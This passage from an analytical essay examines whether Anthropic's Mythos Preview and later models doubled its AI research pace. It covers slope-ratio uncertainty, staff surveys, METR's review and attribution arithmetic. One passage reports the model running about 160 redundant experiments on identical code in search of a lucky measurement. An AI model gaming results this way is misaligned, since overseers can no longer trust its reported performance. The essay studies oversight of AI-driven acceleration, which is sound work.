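If each score could be off by 3 points, independently of the others, and the baseline slope is exactly right, the error in the 16-point gain is $3\sqrt{2} \approx 4.2$ points. The ratio would then range from 2.0, for a gain of 11.8 points, to 3.4, for a gain of 20.2. For the comparison with Opus 4.6, the same error gives a wider range, from 1.7 to 4.8, because the gain is smaller and the period shorter.

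If 3 points is the standard error of each score, these ranges cover only one standard error, and the 95% interval for the first ratio would run from 1.3 to 4.0. If the two baseline scores also have this error, the interval widens to between 1.2 and 6.1, which includes both 2 and 5. The 3-point error is an assumption, but it illustrates how precise the index would have to be for a ratio like this to be conclusive.

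The dates are debatable too. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to date models from when they became available inside the company, but had to use release dates. Anthropic's staff could use an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before its announcement. Using that date raises the ratio to 3.9 if Opus 4.5 is still dated from its release. If Opus 4.5 was also in internal use for six weeks before its release, and is dated from then, the ratio returns to 2.66.

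A steep slope between two models may also come from a single jump. At the baseline pace, the index would have risen by 6 points between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, so the jump would be about 10 points. If the old pace then resumed, the ratio measured from Opus 4.5 would fall to about 1.45 after another year. In a separate analysis of the industry's progress, Epoch AI found that reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) were a step ahead of other models and also improved two to three times as fast on three of its four measures. But several other curves fitted about as well, and the fourth measure showed no acceleration.

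### Human research or AI assistance?

Anthropic uses the overall slope to rule out the possibility that AI has accelerated progress. If progress hasn't sped up, AI can't have sped it up. For Mythos Preview the slope had risen, so the verdict depended on whether AI had caused the rise.

Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research. It interviewed the people involved, who said the AI models available at the time had not helped them significantly. The company calls this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it can least substantiate in public, because the details of the advances are sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more information. Interviews can show where an idea came from, but they are less reliable for estimating how much time AI saved in testing it, since nobody ran the same project without AI.

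A second argument is that the slope doesn't show what Mythos Preview itself can contribute, because any AI assistance behind its score must have come from earlier models. This is correct, but it applies equally to every new model. If each model is judged only by its own contribution, evaluators can't see that contribution in the slope until its successors are scored, and by then the company may have used the model for months.

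Anthropic also followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. The contributions were real but smaller than first thought, and for some of them the model had carried out a plan that a person specified. The company acknowledges that checking only the positive claims introduces some selection bias.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview didn't cross the threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. The most important reason was that its Responsible Scaling Officer judged the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. In one of the failures Anthropic published, the model ran about 160 extra experiments on an optimisation task, mostly on identical code, in search of a lucky measurement.

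With the penalties used earlier, "absent" requires a probability below 10% that both parts of the threshold are met. If an evaluator gave a 70% chance that the rate had really doubled, the chance that automation was responsible, given a doubling, would have to be below about 14%. Outsiders would be unlikely to go that low on the basis of interviews they can't examine.

### Asking the staff

Anthropic relied on such judgments because its automated research tasks could no longer show that a model was below the threshold. Mythos Preview, like the models immediately before it, scored above the marks for top human performance on those tasks. For Claude Opus 4.6, the company therefore surveyed 16 staff.

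In May 2026, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that used the survey and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, and criticised its small sample, its framing and how finely its questions divided the answers. METR's earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the risk report relies substantially on evidence that isn't public.

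METR's most important objection is that the argument doesn't account for substantial acceleration before research is fully automated. A staff member may correctly judge that a model can't replace a junior colleague, even though it makes everyone's experiments much faster. Anthropic answers in the Mythos Preview card that a dramatic speed-up from narrow abilities is unlikely and would be obvious to its staff if it happened.

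For Mythos Preview, Anthropic surveyed 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of qualifying after three more months of scaffolding work. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as they had for the previous model, but it didn't do so this time. If evaluators question only the people who say yes, they will correct overestimates but not underestimates. One yes out of 18 also doesn't imply a 6% probability that the model qualifies, because the respondents may all share a blind spot, or the one dissenter may have seen the most relevant work.

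Technical staff also estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive on average. Anthropic argued that this would less than double the overall rate of progress, because testing ideas also takes computing power. It estimated that doubling the rate would take roughly ten times as much uplift, or about 40-fold. If the rate of progress grows as a power of productivity, the exponent is $\ln 2/\ln 40 = 0.19$, and a fourfold uplift speeds up progress by only about 30%.

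Output is easier to count than productivity, but it has the same problem. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, calculated that this implies coding agents more than doubled researchers' effective output, if a line of code is worth as much as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions. With the exponent above, doubling output would speed up progress by about 14%, so even a correct estimate of uplift is not enough to determine the rate of progress.

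### Eleven weeks with internal data

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic still maintained that its models had not reached the threshold. It invited METR to examine that claim, as Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop described above). METR investigated for 11 weeks and published its findings on 5 November. It drew on benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, and about 15 interviews with key staff.

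METR's main finding was that Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's broader judgment that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. Under the interval rule, progress clearly accelerated, but whether it doubled is undecided.

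The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a lower figure of 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The public models' scores alone, thezvi argues, could still fit a single jump at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace. The scores of three stronger internal models don't fit that pattern. They are probably the most useful thing METR obtained, because a few more months of scores can help distinguish a single jump from a lasting change in pace, which reanalysing the old scores can't do.

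Based on the compute records, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Rodriguez explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started it but would not account for how long it lasted. METR's best guess, with a great deal of uncertainty, was that AI assistance caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025, so Anthropic could have been right in April to attribute Mythos Preview's gains to human research, even if AI caused most of the acceleration by the autumn.

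Staff polls gave much larger numbers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR regarded these informal polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. With the exponent of 0.19, a 12-fold uplift would speed up progress by a factor of 1.6.

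The estimate still has weaknesses despite the greater access. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement in research as a whole, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If METR chose October 2025 because the line appears to bend there, the ratio is probably also too high, for the same reason that the best of several checkpoints looks better than it is.

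Readers can't judge most of this for themselves. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including much of the reasoning behind the 80%. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could help other developers to accelerate (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Even so, METR was able to compare Anthropic's public August risk report with a private version and other internal data, and to report that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

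### How a two-part test turns on attribution

METR compared the new rate with the historical one, whereas Anthropic's policy compares it with the rate expected without significant AI contributions. These differ if other causes have also sped up progress. Let $R$ be the current rate as a multiple of the old one and $a$ the share of the acceleration due to AI. Without AI, the rate would be $1 + (1-a)(R-1)$, and the ratio that the policy asks for is

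$$\frac{R}{1 + (1-a)(R-1)}$$

This assumes that the causes add up and that AI contributed nothing to the old rate.

| Measured acceleration | AI caused none | AI caused 50% | AI caused 80% | AI caused all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 (METR's estimate) | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 2.66 (Anterola and colleagues) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 4.3 (Anthropic's highest for Mythos Preview) | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 4.3 |

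If AI caused none of the acceleration, the ratio is 1 however steep the slope. This is why Anthropic could report a slope ratio of 4.3 and still find that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold. If AI caused half of the acceleration, the ratio stays below 2 at any slope. METR's central estimates give a ratio of 1.6, the same as the figure derived from the staff polls, but both are so rough that the match may be a coincidence.

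On this literal reading, METR's numbers fall short of the threshold. If AI's share stayed at 80%, the overall rate would have to rise to about 2.7 times the old one to meet it, which is still inside METR's 95% interval. But the rate is already very close to double the historical one, and the second condition requires only that it be plausible that automation was substantially responsible. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, read the report and the policy together and thought the threshold appeared to have been crossed. The verdict can therefore depend on the choice of baseline even when evaluators agree on the data.

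A literal reading also makes the second condition nearly redundant, because the first already rules out every other cause. Anterola and colleagues prefer to measure only the rate when the cause is uncertain. Faster progress, whether people or machines produce it, leaves less time to prepare for other dangers. Measuring only the rate makes the verdict much easier for outsiders to check, but it also triggers precautions when a company merely hires more researchers or buys more computers.

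### A verdict based on a forecast

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR's report, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and said it was not relying on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this, because either observing or expecting a doubling is enough.

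Anthropic thus reached a "present" verdict without stating that AI had already doubled its rate of progress. A forecast is useful for a safety threshold because, unlike a slope, it can be made before the feedback loop has run for long. It also avoids the timing problem that arose with Mythos Preview, since a company can expect a new model to accelerate research before any successor has been scored.

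But a forecast can't establish whether the doubling has happened, and it gives a developer a lot of discretion. In April, Anthropic had a measured slope ratio that might have been above 2, and attributed it to human research. In November, it had an outside estimate of 1.9 and based its decision on expectations. The later decision was more cautious, and METR's evidence on the role of AI had made it easier to defend. An outsider with only the policy's wording could not have predicted either decision from the measured ratio.

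Evaluators can at least check a forecast afterwards if it is specific. Anthropic could publish the index score it expects from its next model by a certain date, and the score that the old trend would give. The baseline pace of 16.4 points a year adds about 8 points in six months, and double that pace adds about 16. If each score has a standard error of 3 points, the 8-point difference between the forecasts is a little under two standard errors, so a single model would provide only moderate evidence about which forecast was right. After a full year the difference would be 16 points, or nearly four standard errors.
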